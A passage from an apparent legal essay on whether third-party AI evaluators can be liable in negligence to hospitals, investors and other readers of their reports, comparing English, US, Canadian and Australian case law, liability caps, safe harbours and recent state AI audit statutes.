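The lack of standards is a separate objection to liability. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend is "notoriously difficult". BSA, a software industry group, warned Californian legislators against favouring particular methods too early, and a judge choosing between two expert witnesses could accidentally do so.

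This objection bears more on breach than on duty. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), English courts have generally held that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts. An evaluator that chose one defensible method over another would therefore usually win even if it owed a duty. But an evaluator that misread its own logs or tested the wrong version would be careless even without an auditing standard to judge it by.

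### Readers who can protect themselves

A fund that invests £50 million can demand warranties from the developer, or pay the evaluator to accept responsibility, as Barclays could have paid Grant Thornton. Someone buying shares on the stock market cannot negotiate, but can spread their money across many companies. A two-partner dental practice that relies on the report can neither negotiate such protection nor spread its risk.

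A single duty owed to a thousand customers would also be cheaper than having each of them negotiate separately with the evaluator about the same findings. The evaluator could reply that it can publish standard terms and let any customer buy protection online. That is a good answer if it does offer such terms, because only the customers who want protection would then pay for it.

### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

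The case for a duty starts with the fact that developers choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe confidential contracts that developers and evaluators negotiate one by one, and say that developers sometimes do not disclose who the evaluator was. They recommend standard terms, partly to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor.

A hospital cannot easily tell a careful report from a careless one if both conclude that the agent is safe. Careful testing costs more, so a careless evaluator can charge less, and a developer that wants the report only for its sales brochure has no reason to pay more. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Liability would make careless testing more expensive and so narrow the price gap.

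The evaluator's best reply is that this doesn't require a court to impose a duty. A careful evaluator could promise to compensate named readers for its mistakes, which a careless rival could not afford to do. That might work for hospital groups and banks, whose lawyers would notice if the promise was missing, but the dentists probably wouldn't.

### The missing claimant

Lord Bridge was willing to leave Caparo without a claim partly because a company can sue its own auditors, for instance if they carelessly miss a director's theft. Accounts that overstate profits can also harm a company. In *Re Thomas Gerrard & Son* (1967), a managing director had falsified the stock figures, and the auditors had to compensate the company for dividends it would not have paid if it had known its true profits.

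An AI developer also has a contract with its evaluator, but a report that is too favourable may cause it no loss, because the developer sells more agents and raises money at a higher share price. It has no reason to sue, and would struggle to prove any damage if it did.

Suppose instead that the evaluator misread its logs the other way and reported 40 forbidden file openings that never happened. The developer postpones its launch, loses £3 million in sales and has good reason to sue the evaluator under their contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors might need legal protection because they may fear such lawsuits over findings that hurt a company's products or share price.

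The difference could affect what evaluators report when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a false alarm would cost the evaluator £100,000 on average, allowing for the chance that the developer sues, and a false all-clear would cost it £25,000 in lost reputation. An evaluator that cared only about money would report a fault only if it was more than 80% sure the fault existed, because at 80% the expected cost is £20,000 whichever way it reports. If a duty to customers raised the average cost of a false all-clear to £100,000, the threshold would fall to 50%. These figures are invented, but an evaluator would have a financial reason to be lenient whenever a false alarm would cost it more than a false all-clear.

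Developers may have a further reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of being sued can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks they do not yet understand. An outside report that identifies a danger could later help an injured person prove that the developer knew about it.

### Reputation, regulators and the developer's own losses

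Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be careful. METR's influence depends on people believing its findings, so a serious mistake could greatly reduce that influence. But readers can hold a mistake against an evaluator only if they discover it, and developers often control the evidence. Commercial evaluators must also please the developers who hire them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. Standard & Poor's accepted ABN Amro's volatility figure without checking it, even though it had a worldwide reputation to protect.

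Regulators could punish evaluators even if nobody sues them. The UK's Financial Reporting Council can fine company auditors, but AI evaluators appear to have no equivalent supervisor in Britain. California is creating one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a law enacted on 9 September 2026 requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, which check whether AI systems comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. This may deter carelessness, but removing an auditor from the register does not compensate a hospital that has lost £4 million.

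A stronger reply is that developers do suffer when their products fail. If the hospital recovers its £4 million from the developer, the developer has its own loss and can sue the evaluator, arguing that it released the agent because of the careless report. If the developer becomes insolvent, its liquidator can bring the claim and does not need to stay on good terms with the evaluator.

This closes much of the gap for deployers but little of it for investors. A developer that issued shares at an inflated price gained from the evaluator's mistake, at least until the mistake was discovered. A developer whose sales contracts limit its liability to £100,000 has little loss to pass on. To sue the evaluator, the developer would also have to prove in public that the agent was defective, while other customers were deciding whether to sue the developer.

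English judges have occasionally created a duty to close a gap of this kind. In *White v Jones* (1995), a man asked his solicitors to prepare a new will leaving £9,000 to each of his two daughters. They delayed, and he died before it was ready. The daughters lost their legacies but had no contract with the solicitors, and the estate, which could have sued, had lost nothing. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the solicitors owed the daughters a duty of care.

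A hospital could cite *White v Jones*, but with some difficulty. The father wanted his daughters to have the money, so a duty to them served the purpose of his instructions, whereas a developer's interests can conflict with its customers'. The daughters were also two known people who had each lost a fixed sum. The case helps a hospital for which the developer specifically commissioned the report. It hardly helps a stock-market investor, because even if no one else can claim, the evaluator may not know who will read the report or why. The lack of another claimant is therefore a good reason not to apply *Caparo*'s result automatically, but it is probably not enough to create a duty where the evaluator's purpose and intended readers weigh against one.

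### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute does not depend on developers for its fees, so there is much less reason to worry that its reports are bought for show. *Robinson* confirmed that public bodies are generally liable in negligence on the same principles as private individuals, but investors who sue public supervisors have tended to lose.

In *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1987), people had deposited money with a company that the colony's commissioner had registered. The company failed, and the depositors alleged that he should have known it was being run fraudulently. The Privy Council held that he owed them no duty, even though the registration system existed partly to protect depositors. An investor who relied on a model evaluation that the Institute published for general information would have a weaker claim than those depositors.

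If the Institute were liable, taxpayers would fund any damages, and officials who feared claims might publish less. But readers may trust a government's findings more than a private firm's. If the Institute told a named hospital that a particular agent was suitable for a particular task, its public status should not protect it from a claim. If the claimant is an NHS hospital, damages would mostly move public money from one budget to another, so the cost to taxpayers is a poor reason to refuse them.

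### Evaluators that charge nothing

An evaluator that takes no fee may still receive something valuable from the developer. METR investigated the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using tokens that OpenAI paid for. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts their cost at $400,000. But METR cannot use tokens to pay damages or an insurance premium.

In *Burgess v Lejonvarn* (2017), an architect helped two friends with a garden project without charging them, and they sued her over its cost and quality. The Court of Appeal held that she had no contract with them but did owe them a duty of care in the services she actually provided. She had no duty to provide further services, and at the later trial the judge found that she had not been careless. By analogy, an unpaid evaluator can stop testing when its money runs out, but it should not carelessly report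 the result of a test it never finished.

The Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 helps volunteers a little by requiring courts to consider, when deciding whether someone was careless, whether that person was acting for the benefit of society. The Act affects breach but does not change the rules on duty.

Unpaid evaluators may also face claims from developers. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that a company that gave a careless reference for a former representative owed him a duty of care. If an evaluator's report was carelessly harsh, a developer that had cooperated with the evaluator could cite *Spring* to argue that it was owed a similar duty, even without a contract.

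The policy case for liability is weakest against an evaluator that tests a model on its own initiative and publishes the results for free. It has no client to please and no fee from which to buy insurance, and its readers have paid nothing. An unpaid evaluator that agrees to advise a particular hospital has a much weaker objection to owing a duty.

### Certificates that would protect developers

Some proposals would use liability to encourage developers to seek outside evaluation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an incentive in which developers receive immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as third-party auditing and disclosure. The theory is that companies will be more open about risks if openness does not expose them to claims.

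The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but put the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The only penalty for a certifier, however bad its conduct, would have been the loss of its designation.

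The bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill did not fully advance that year. Fathom planned to try again in 2026 with a different form of legal protection.

SB 813 became law without the liability shield when Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026. The approved text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire these organizations, which may accept fees from the companies they assess as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

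The change matters for evaluators as well as victims. If a certificate took away an injured patient's claim against the developer and the hospital, and the certifier owed her no duty, she would have nobody to sue. An English court applying a shield like the original one would therefore have a strong reason to hold the certifier responsible, unless the legislation protected the certifier too. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a system in ways the developer could not have prevented even by following best practice. They warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

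Illinois has made annual independent audits compulsory for large frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The lead auditor must sign the report, and auditors must follow generally accepted standards, though most of these have yet to be written for frontier AI. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

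Two other measures were at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a legislative commission to study verification organisations, including whether the state should license them, and to report by 1 November 2026. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft, which has not become law, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

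### Legal protection for good-faith evaluators

Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor" rule that would protect evaluators from lawsuits and from retaliation, such as account suspension, if they act in good faith and follow recognised practice. An evaluator would also have to handle sensitive information properly and disclose problems responsibly, and a court could decide afterwards whether it had met the conditions. Developers could promise much of this protection by contract, without legislation. SB 813 as enacted contains no such protection.

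A safe harbour that covered only developers' claims would reduce the pressure on evaluators to write lenient reports, without limiting claims by hospitals or investors. Complete immunity from developers' claims would go too far, because evaluators could then raise careless false alarms with little risk to themselves. If the safe harbour also covered hospitals' claims, evaluators might again risk little by being lenient. The paper aims to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

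### Compulsory insurance and liability caps

Compulsory insurance would make a duty more useful to claimants and less frightening to evaluators. English solicitors' firms must carry at least £2 million of cover for each claim, and the EU's AI Act requires its certifiers to insure themselves. SB 813 does not require verification organisations to do so. Insurers would find it hard to price cover for AI evaluators because they have almost no past claims to study. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their ordinary policies, and they want governments to decide quickly whether to allow these exclusions. A broad exclusion would leave an evaluator without cover for its main business.

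The other option is to cap liability. The Companies Act 2006 lets a company and its auditor agree to limit the auditor's liability to the company for negligence. Shareholders must approve the agreement, which can cover only one financial year and cannot reduce the auditor's liability below what is fair and reasonable. It does not limit claims by anyone else. An AI evaluator can already negotiate a similar cap with a developer, but it mainly needs protection from readers who have no contract with it. Only legislation, or a notice that satisfies the Unfair Contract Terms Act, could limit those readers' claims.

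The effect of a cap would depend heavily on its details. Suppose Parliament limited an evaluator's liability to ten times its fee, or £2 million in the example. A single hospital that lost £4 million would recover half. If twenty hospitals had each lost £4 million and the cap covered all their claims together, each would receive £100,000. If the cap applied to each claim separately, the evaluator could owe £40 million. Tying the cap to the fee would also mean that an unpaid evaluator owed nothing, and it would give a paid one a reason to keep its fee low and charge for other services instead.

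Capping liability at a fixed sum, matched to the insurance that evaluators had to carry, would avoid the problems with using a multiple of the fee. Parliament could set such a cap, but a judge could not. A judge can limit a duty to particular readers and risks but, without a cap, might refuse to recognise any duty to a large group of customers, even if a capped duty would be fairer.

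## American law on evaluators and relying parties

The Supreme Court of California weighed most of these policy arguments in 1992, when it decided which investors could sue a careless auditor. That decision may matter more to AI evaluators than any English judgment, because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, METR is in Berkeley, and many of these developers' investors and customers are American and would sue at home. An English hospital that lost money in England could still argue for English law, because English courts generally start from the law of the place where the damage occurred.

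They would find no single American rule, because each state has its own law of negligence. Chief Justice Lucas, in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), compared three main rules before choosing one for California. (Federal securities law gives some investors a separate claim that does not depend on these rules.)

### New York's near-contract rule

The narrowest of the three comes from two judgments by Benjamin Cardozo in New York. In *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans asked a public weigher to certify their weight for the buyer. The certificate was wrong, and the court held the weigher liable to the buyer even though the two had no contract. Cardozo later explained that giving the buyer the certificate had been the "end and aim of the transaction".

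In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender made three unsecured loans totalling $165,000 to a company whose balance sheet showed a net worth of $1 million. The company was insolvent, and its auditors had failed to follow a paper trail that would have revealed this. They had supplied 32 numbered copies of their opinion, knowing the company would show them to people it did business with, but nobody had told the auditors about this lender or any particular loan. Cardozo set aside the jury's award for negligence because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed the lender to pursue a claim for fraud.

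New York's highest court restated the rule in *Credit Alliance v Arthur Andersen* (1985). An accountant can be liable in negligence to a third party only if it knew that the client would use the report for a particular purpose and that a known party was meant to rely on it for that purpose. The accountant must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party would rely on the report. Deciding two cases together, the court rejected a claim by a lender that alleged only that the auditors knew or should have known of its reliance, but allowed a claim by another lender that had met the auditors and discussed the audits with them frequently.

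The requirement of linking conduct makes New York stricter than England. If a developer told the evaluator that it was commissioning a report solely to show to one hospital, an English court would probably find a duty of care, but a New York court might not unless the evaluator had dealt directly with the hospital. Lucas noted that the New York judges had given no reason for this requirement. He suggested that accepting the work with full knowledge of its purpose might be enough to meet it, since in an earlier New York case accountants owed a duty to investors in a partnership whose own rules required the audit.

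In *Security Pacific v Peat Marwick* (1992), New York's highest court held that a lender's unsolicited call to the auditor was not enough to provide the link. The fund that questioned the evaluator before investing has the strongest claim of the four investors under English law, but it could lose in New York if the evaluator had done the work for another purpose.

Some states have been even stricter. *At the interface of law and accounting*, an article from about 2000, reports that Pennsylvania and Virginia then required an actual contract between the accountant and the claimant. Eight other states had passed statutes since 1986 to limit accountants' liability. The Supreme Court of Arkansas read its state's statute to bar outsiders' negligence claims against an accountant unless the accountant had identified in writing who was meant to rely on the work and had sent them a copy.

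These statutes were written for accountants, and Michigan's appears to protect only certified public accountants. They may therefore not protect an AI evaluator that is not an accounting firm, even if its work closely resembles an audit.

### The limited-group rule of section 552

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements that summarise and try to improve state law. A Restatement binds a state's courts only if they have adopted it. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in business.

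Under section 552, the claimant must belong to "a limited group of persons" whom the supplier intends to guide, or knows that its client intends to guide. The loss must come from a transaction that the supplier intended the information to influence or knew its client intended it to influence, or from a substantially similar transaction. The claimant must also have been justified in relying on the information.

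The Restatement illustrates the rule with examples about auditors. If a client says it needs an audit to borrow $50,000 from a bank, the auditor may be liable to whichever bank makes the loan, even if the client named a different one. But if the auditor took the work on the express understanding that only one named bank would see the report, it is not liable to others. An auditor who does an ordinary annual audit, knowing only that lenders and investors commonly use such reports, is not liable to any of them. An auditor is also not liable if the risk grows materially, for instance when a supplier that was considering selling goods to the client on credit instead buys a controlling stake in the client.

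An English court applying *Caparo* would probably reach the same results, though section 552 might be slightly more generous to repeat investors because it covers "substantially similar" transactions. Lord Justice Denning would not have compensated Mr Candler for his second investment, but under section 552 Mr Candler could have argued that it was substantially similar to his first. A hospital that bought an agent for staff rotas and then let it handle prescriptions would have a much weaker argument, because the risk had changed.

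William Prosser, who was responsible for drafting the section, admitted that nobody was entirely satisfied with its language and added, "if anyone can do better, it will be most welcome". The section has still attracted more support than its rivals. *At the interface of law and accounting* counts twenty states that followed it or a variation.

### The foreseeability rule and its retreat

The Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted the broadest rule in *Rosenblum v Adler* (1983). People who had acquired a company's shares sued its auditors for approving fraudulent accounts. The court saw no reason to treat accountants differently from other suppliers of products and services. It thought that wider liability would encourage more careful audits, and that accountants could insure themselves and pass on the cost.

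Even under this rule, the auditor owed a duty only to foreseeable users who had received the accounts from the company itself for a proper business purpose. Someone who found them in a library or a government file could not sue. Lucas objected that such a reader is just as foreseeable as one who gets the accounts from the company, and that the auditor does not control whom the company sends them to.

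Wisconsin adopted a foreseeability rule in the same year, though its judges could still limit liability for public policy reasons. Mississippi's highest court endorsed one in 1987. In 1995 New Jersey's legislature replaced *Rosenblum* for accountants with a test much like New York's. Under that test, a bank can sue only if the accountant has acknowledged in writing that the bank intends to rely on the accountant's work. By about 2000, only Mississippi and Wisconsin still applied a foreseeability rule to accountants.

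A hospital in New Jersey could argue that *Rosenblum*'s reasoning still applies to AI evaluators, because the state's statute protects only accountants. An evaluator would reply that it makes little sense to impose a wider duty on a new profession than on an established one with detailed standards and better access to insurance.

### The Osborne Computer investors

*Bily* arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer Corporation, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Adam Osborne founded the company in 1980, and by the autumn of 1982 its sales had reached $10 million a month. It planned to offer shares to the public in early 1983 but postponed the offering on its bankers' advice. To keep going, it obtained loans and loan guarantees from private investors, who received warrants entitling them to buy shares cheaply later. Other investors bought shares outright,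 including Robert Bily, a director of the company, who paid Adam Osborne $1.5 million for 37,500 shares.

The accounting firm Arthur Young approved Osborne's 1982 accounts without qualification on 11 February 1983, and the partner in charge delivered 100 printed sets of its opinion. The accounts showed an operating profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. Sales then fell sharply. Customers stopped buying the old computer when a new model appeared, but the company could not make enough of the new one quickly. By June, IBM was a major competitor. Osborne filed for bankruptcy on 13 September, and the investors lost their money.

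At trial, the investors' expert identified more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and concluded that the company had understated its liabilities by about $3 million, so that its small reported profit should have been a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities by January and recommended telling the board about weaknesses in the company's accounting controls, but superiors rejected the recommendation. The jury found Arthur Young negligent, though not liable for fraud or negligent misrepresentation, and awarded the investors about $4.3 million, roughly 75% of what each had invested.

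The Supreme Court of California overturned the award by five votes to two. Lucas, for the majority, divided claimants into three classes:

- **Clients** can sue for any negligence in the audit.
- **Intended beneficiaries**, whom the auditor meant to influence in a specific transaction or type of transaction, can sue only for negligent misrepresentation. They must prove that the report contained a false statement, that the auditor had no reasonable grounds for believing it, and that they justifiably relied on it.
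- **Other readers** can sue only for fraud, even if the auditor could easily have foreseen that they would rely on the report.

The investors could not keep the award because they were not Arthur Young's clients and the jury had rejected their claim for negligent misrepresentation. One group could still argue in the lower court that Arthur Young had aided a fraud by the company.

Under the jury instruction Lucas proposed, an auditor intends to influence a transaction if it knows "with substantial certainty" that the claimant, or a particular class that includes the claimant, will rely on its statement. Lord Oliver required only that reliance be likely, so an evaluator that knew who its readers were but was unsure they would rely on its report may be harder to sue in California than in England.

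### Why the court protected auditors

The court's first reason was that the auditor's liability could be far out of proportion to its fault. The client prepares the accounts and controls who receives the audit report. By the time investors sue, the client has often failed, leaving the auditor as the only solvent defendant. The report may also have had little effect on their decision to invest. Osborne's investors had seen the company's spectacular sales, and Lucas doubted that news of a $3 million loss would have stopped them from investing at all.

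This reasoning suits METR's review of Anthropic's risk report better than a model evaluation, in which the evaluator produces the findings itself.

Lucas also contrasted the weight of a load of beans, which anyone can check, with an audit opinion, which depends on professional judgement at every stage. An AI evaluator's count of how often a model opened forbidden files is much like the weight of the beans, but the evaluator's prediction of how a model will behave may be much more uncertain than any auditor's opinion.

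The second reason was that investors and lenders can usually protect themselves. They can investigate the company, commission their own audit, negotiate better terms or ask the auditor to report to them directly. This argument is weaker against small readers such as the two-partner dental practice.

The third reason was that wider liability might not produce better audits. Lucas cited an economist's argument that liability encourages care only if careful auditors are less likely to have to pay than careless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a client's collapse a careless auditor would have to pay in 60% of cases and a careful one in 55%. Extra care would reduce the risk by only five percentage points, so the auditor might prefer to avoid risky clients. Lucas expected auditors to withdraw first from new industries in which many companies fail. AI development is such an industry,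 and AI evaluators have fewer agreed standards than auditors for proving that they were careful.

*Watching the Watchdog* (Shore, 2000) argues the opposite, that auditors should be liable to any investor who loses money by reasonably relying on a negligent audit. Auditors can charge more for risky work, negotiate a higher fee if they discover a problem partway through, and spread their losses across many clients. The first two points also apply to commercial AI evaluators, but not to evaluators that charge nothing. An evaluator with three or four large clients also has little opportunity to spread its losses.

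### The investor and the hospital under each rule

In the running example, suppose the investor read the report on the evaluator's website and bought the developer's shares on the stock market. The developer gave the report to the hospital, having told the evaluator that it would show the report to hospitals choosing an agent. The evaluator had no direct contact with the investor or the hospital.

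| Rule | Investor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Near-contract (*Credit Alliance*) | No duty | Probably no duty without direct dealings |
| Limited group (section 552 and *Bily*) | No duty | Probably a duty |
| Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Probably no duty, because the report did not come from the developer | Duty |

The investor probably loses even under *Rosenblum*, although Wisconsin's version of the foreseeability rule might give it a better chance. Whether the hospital wins depends heavily on the state. In New York, it could strengthen its claim by meeting with the evaluator and getting it to agree to test the agent for the hospital's purposes. In California, it should ask the developer to tell the evaluator, before the work begins, which hospitals will use the report and for what decisions.

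Nothing indicates that METR meant to influence share purchases, so someone who bought Anthropic shares because of METR's November reports would probably be in the third *Bily* class and would have to prove fraud.

### Evaluations as protected speech

An evaluator sued in California may be able to have the claim dismissed early because the evaluation is speech on a public issue. The state's anti-SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") statute aims to stop people from using lawsuits to silence others. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or other protected conduct connected with a public issue. The claimant must then produce enough evidence to support a viable case. Otherwise, the court strikes out the claim and the claimant generally has to pay the defendant's legal costs. English law has a much narrower early-dismissal procedure, which covers lawsuits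 over disclosures about economic crime.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's tried this defence against the pension fund CalPERS in the California Court of Appeal case *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014). In 2006 and early 2007, CalPERS' agents had put about $1.3 billion into notes issued by three structured investment vehicles, companies that borrowed for short periods to buy longer-term assets. The agencies had given the notes their highest ratings. The vehicles collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and CalPERS lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

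In their ratings, the agencies assumed that if the vehicles could no longer borrow, they could raise cash by selling their assets. CalPERS' expert said there was no basis for this, because the market crisis that stopped the borrowing would also make the assets hard to sell. According to CalPERS, the agencies had helped design the vehicles and usually received their full fees only if the notes went on sale, which required a high rating.

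The court agreed that the ratings concerned a public issue, because many institutions were investing on behalf of a great many people. But it refused to strike out the claim because, applying *Bily*, it found enough evidence that the agencies had meant to influence the limited class of large investors legally allowed to buy the notes. The class had clear boundaries, even though it might number in the thousands. Hospitals licensed to use a certified medical agent could make a similar argument.

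The agencies also argued that a rating is only an opinion about the future. The court replied that these ratings also described the vehicles' present condition, using expert knowledge that investors lacked. An evaluator's statement that an agent stays within its permissions is at least as much about the present as those ratings were.

The agencies' disclaimers did not defeat the claim either, although they warned readers not to rely on the ratings when making investment decisions and CalPERS was a highly sophisticated investor. The California Court of Appeal said that a claimant's reliance is unjustified only if it is "preposterous" or irrational in light of what the claimant knows. CalPERS had little other information because the vehicles' assets were secret. An English court might have been less sympathetic, since a disclaimer was effective against Barclays. Much of the evidence behind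 an AI evaluation is also secret, so a first-page disclaimer may not protect an evaluator in California.

The agencies' other defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In some claims about statements on matters of public concern, the claimant must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Carelessness is not enough, so this protection would completely defeat a negligence claim against an evaluator. Daily Journal's *Anti-SLAPP Happy* reports that the trial judge rejected the defence in 2010, describing the ratings as an economic activity aimed at a limited audience to make money. The appeal court found similar reasoning in other cases persuasive but left the question for later because the parties disputed how public the ratings were.

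No court answered the question. Standard & Poor's settled for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS settles with Moody's for $130 million in ratings case* (2016). The case shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, as Merrick Bank's claim over the certified payment processor did.

The Supreme Court of California has since made the anti-SLAPP defence harder to use for confidential reports. DoubleVerify told advertisers which websites carried adult content or infringed copyright. FilmOn, a video company, sued over the labels DoubleVerify had given it. In *FilmOn.com Inc. v. DoubleVerify Inc*, Cuéllar (2019) wrote for a unanimous court that a statement must contribute to public discussion to qualify for protection under the broadest part of the statute. DoubleVerify's reports did not qualify, because it sent them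 privately to paying clients for business use. But Cuéllar added that a report written for profit can qualify, and gave the example of a consultant's study of waste recycling that led a public board to change its contracts.

An evaluator that publishes a report on the dangers of a frontier model would have a strong anti-SLAPP defence, but under *Bily* it probably owes its readers no duty of care anyway. The hospital that received a confidential report has a much better claim that the evaluator owed it a duty, and under *FilmOn* the evaluator's anti-SLAPP defence to that claim is weaker.

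The statute may help evaluators more when the developer sues. A company that sued over a harsh published report could lose early in the case and have to pay the evaluator's costs. Evaluators in California therefore already have part of the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Endorsers, inspectors and physical injury

American courts, like English ones, are more willing to impose a duty when someone suffers physical harm. In 1966 Mrs Hanberry slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had just bought. *Good Housekeeping* magazine had let the seller use its seal, and told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". She sued the magazine's owner, Hearst, alleging that it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

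Ault (1969), in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, held for a California appeal court that Hanberry had a claim for negligent misrepresentation over an injury from shoes that carried Hearst's seal. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for money, so it had to take reasonable care before issuing the seal. The seal's promise of a refund or replacement did not limit Hearst's liability for her injury. Ault rejected her claim that Hearst should be liable even without negligence, because Hearst had claimed, at most, to have tested samples, and only those who make or supply a product should be liable on that basis for an individual faulty pair.

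An AI certifier that lets a developer display its badge resembles Hearst. If the certifier tests carelessly and a deployer's employee is injured, *Hanberry* would support a claim. The distinction between samples and individual products would matter less, because customers usually receive identical copies of the software. The certifier could still argue that it had not tested a later version.

Later courts limited *Hanberry*. In *Walters v Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported Californian decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and refused to extend it to a magazine that had only run an advertisement. In *Leining v Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), as summarised by Justia, a shopper had paid extra for chicken because its label carried American Humane's certification logo. She sued American Humane for certifying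 the farms carelessly and lost. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that she could not rely on *Hanberry* because she had suffered no physical injury, and that only those for whom American Humane had made the statement could claim for financial loss. A deployer that saw only a badge on a developer's website would have the same difficulty in California.

Unlike the patient injured by the office agent, Hanberry had relied on the seal herself. But section 311 of the Restatement, which Ault quoted, also covers people the speaker should expect to be put in danger if someone else relies on careless information. The patient closely fits this description if the hospital reasonably relied on a report that the agent could not alter prescriptions.

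The patient could also base her claim on section 324A, which applies to someone who undertakes services for another, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If they are careless, they are liable for physical harm to the third person if the carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that their client owed the third person, or if the harm resulted from the client's or the third person's reliance on their work. She could argue that the developer relied on the evaluator's tests when it released the agent. A California appeal court applied the section to a certifier in *FNS Mortgage v Pacific General Group* (1994), a case about defective plumbing pipe that a trade association had listed as meeting the plumbing code.

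Section 324A would be much harder to use against METR over its reports on the DeepSeek and Qwen models, because METR had not undertaken services for either developer. American law also protects publishers of general information. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using a guidebook, and a federal appeal court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products. An evaluator's general research paper is more like the guidebook, while a certificate that tells hospitals exactly how to use an agent safely is closer to a chart.

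### Canada and Australia

Canadian and Australian courts usually reach the same result as *Caparo* on ordinary audits, but by different reasoning. In *Hercules Managements v Ernst & Young* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada kept a version of the two-stage *Anns* test and accepted that auditors who could foresee shareholders' reasonable reliance owed them a prima facie duty. It then rejected the shareholders' claim for investment losses because of indeterminate liability, since the audit was meant to help them supervise management as a group. *Deloitte & Touche v Livent* (2017) moved Canadian law closer to *Caparo* by using the purpose of the auditor's work to decide proximity. Livent, a theatre company whose managers had falsified its accounts, sued its auditor through a receiver. All seven judges refused damages for the auditor's help in attracting investment, but four allowed damages for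 a careless statutory audit, which should have helped shareholders uncover the fraud. In *Esanda Finance v Peat Marwick Hungerfords* (1997), Australia's High Court struck out a lender's claim because it alleged little more than that the auditors should have foreseen the lender's reliance on a borrower's accounts. The High Court has since rejected Lord Bridge's three requirements as a general test, and the *Bathurst* ruling on credit ratings shows that Australian judges can still find a duty to a large class of buyers. A stock-market investor in an AI developer would therefore probably lose in both countries, while a deployer that bought a certified agent may have a better chance in Australia than in England.

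## Claims that do not depend on a common-law duty

A reader who cannot establish a duty of care may still recover damages from an evaluator that promised to be liable to that reader, or that lied. Statutes can also make the writer of a report liable, though few existing ones cover AI evaluators.

### Reliance letters

In a reliance letter, the evaluator tells a named investor or deployer that it may rely on the report, usually as if the evaluator had written it for that reader. Banks routinely ask surveyors and accountants for such letters before they lend. If the evaluator was careless, the reader can sue in contract. The reader must prove that the evaluator failed to take the care it promised and that this caused a loss, but need not satisfy Lord Oliver's conditions in *Caparo*.

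English law enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return or the promise is in a deed. A payment of £1 is enough. A letter that failed as a contract would still be excellent evidence that the evaluator had assumed responsibility to the reader.

The evaluator will normally set conditions, and often a single cap on its liability to all readers combined. A hospital should ask for its own cap, and for the letter to name the version of the agent the hospital is buying.

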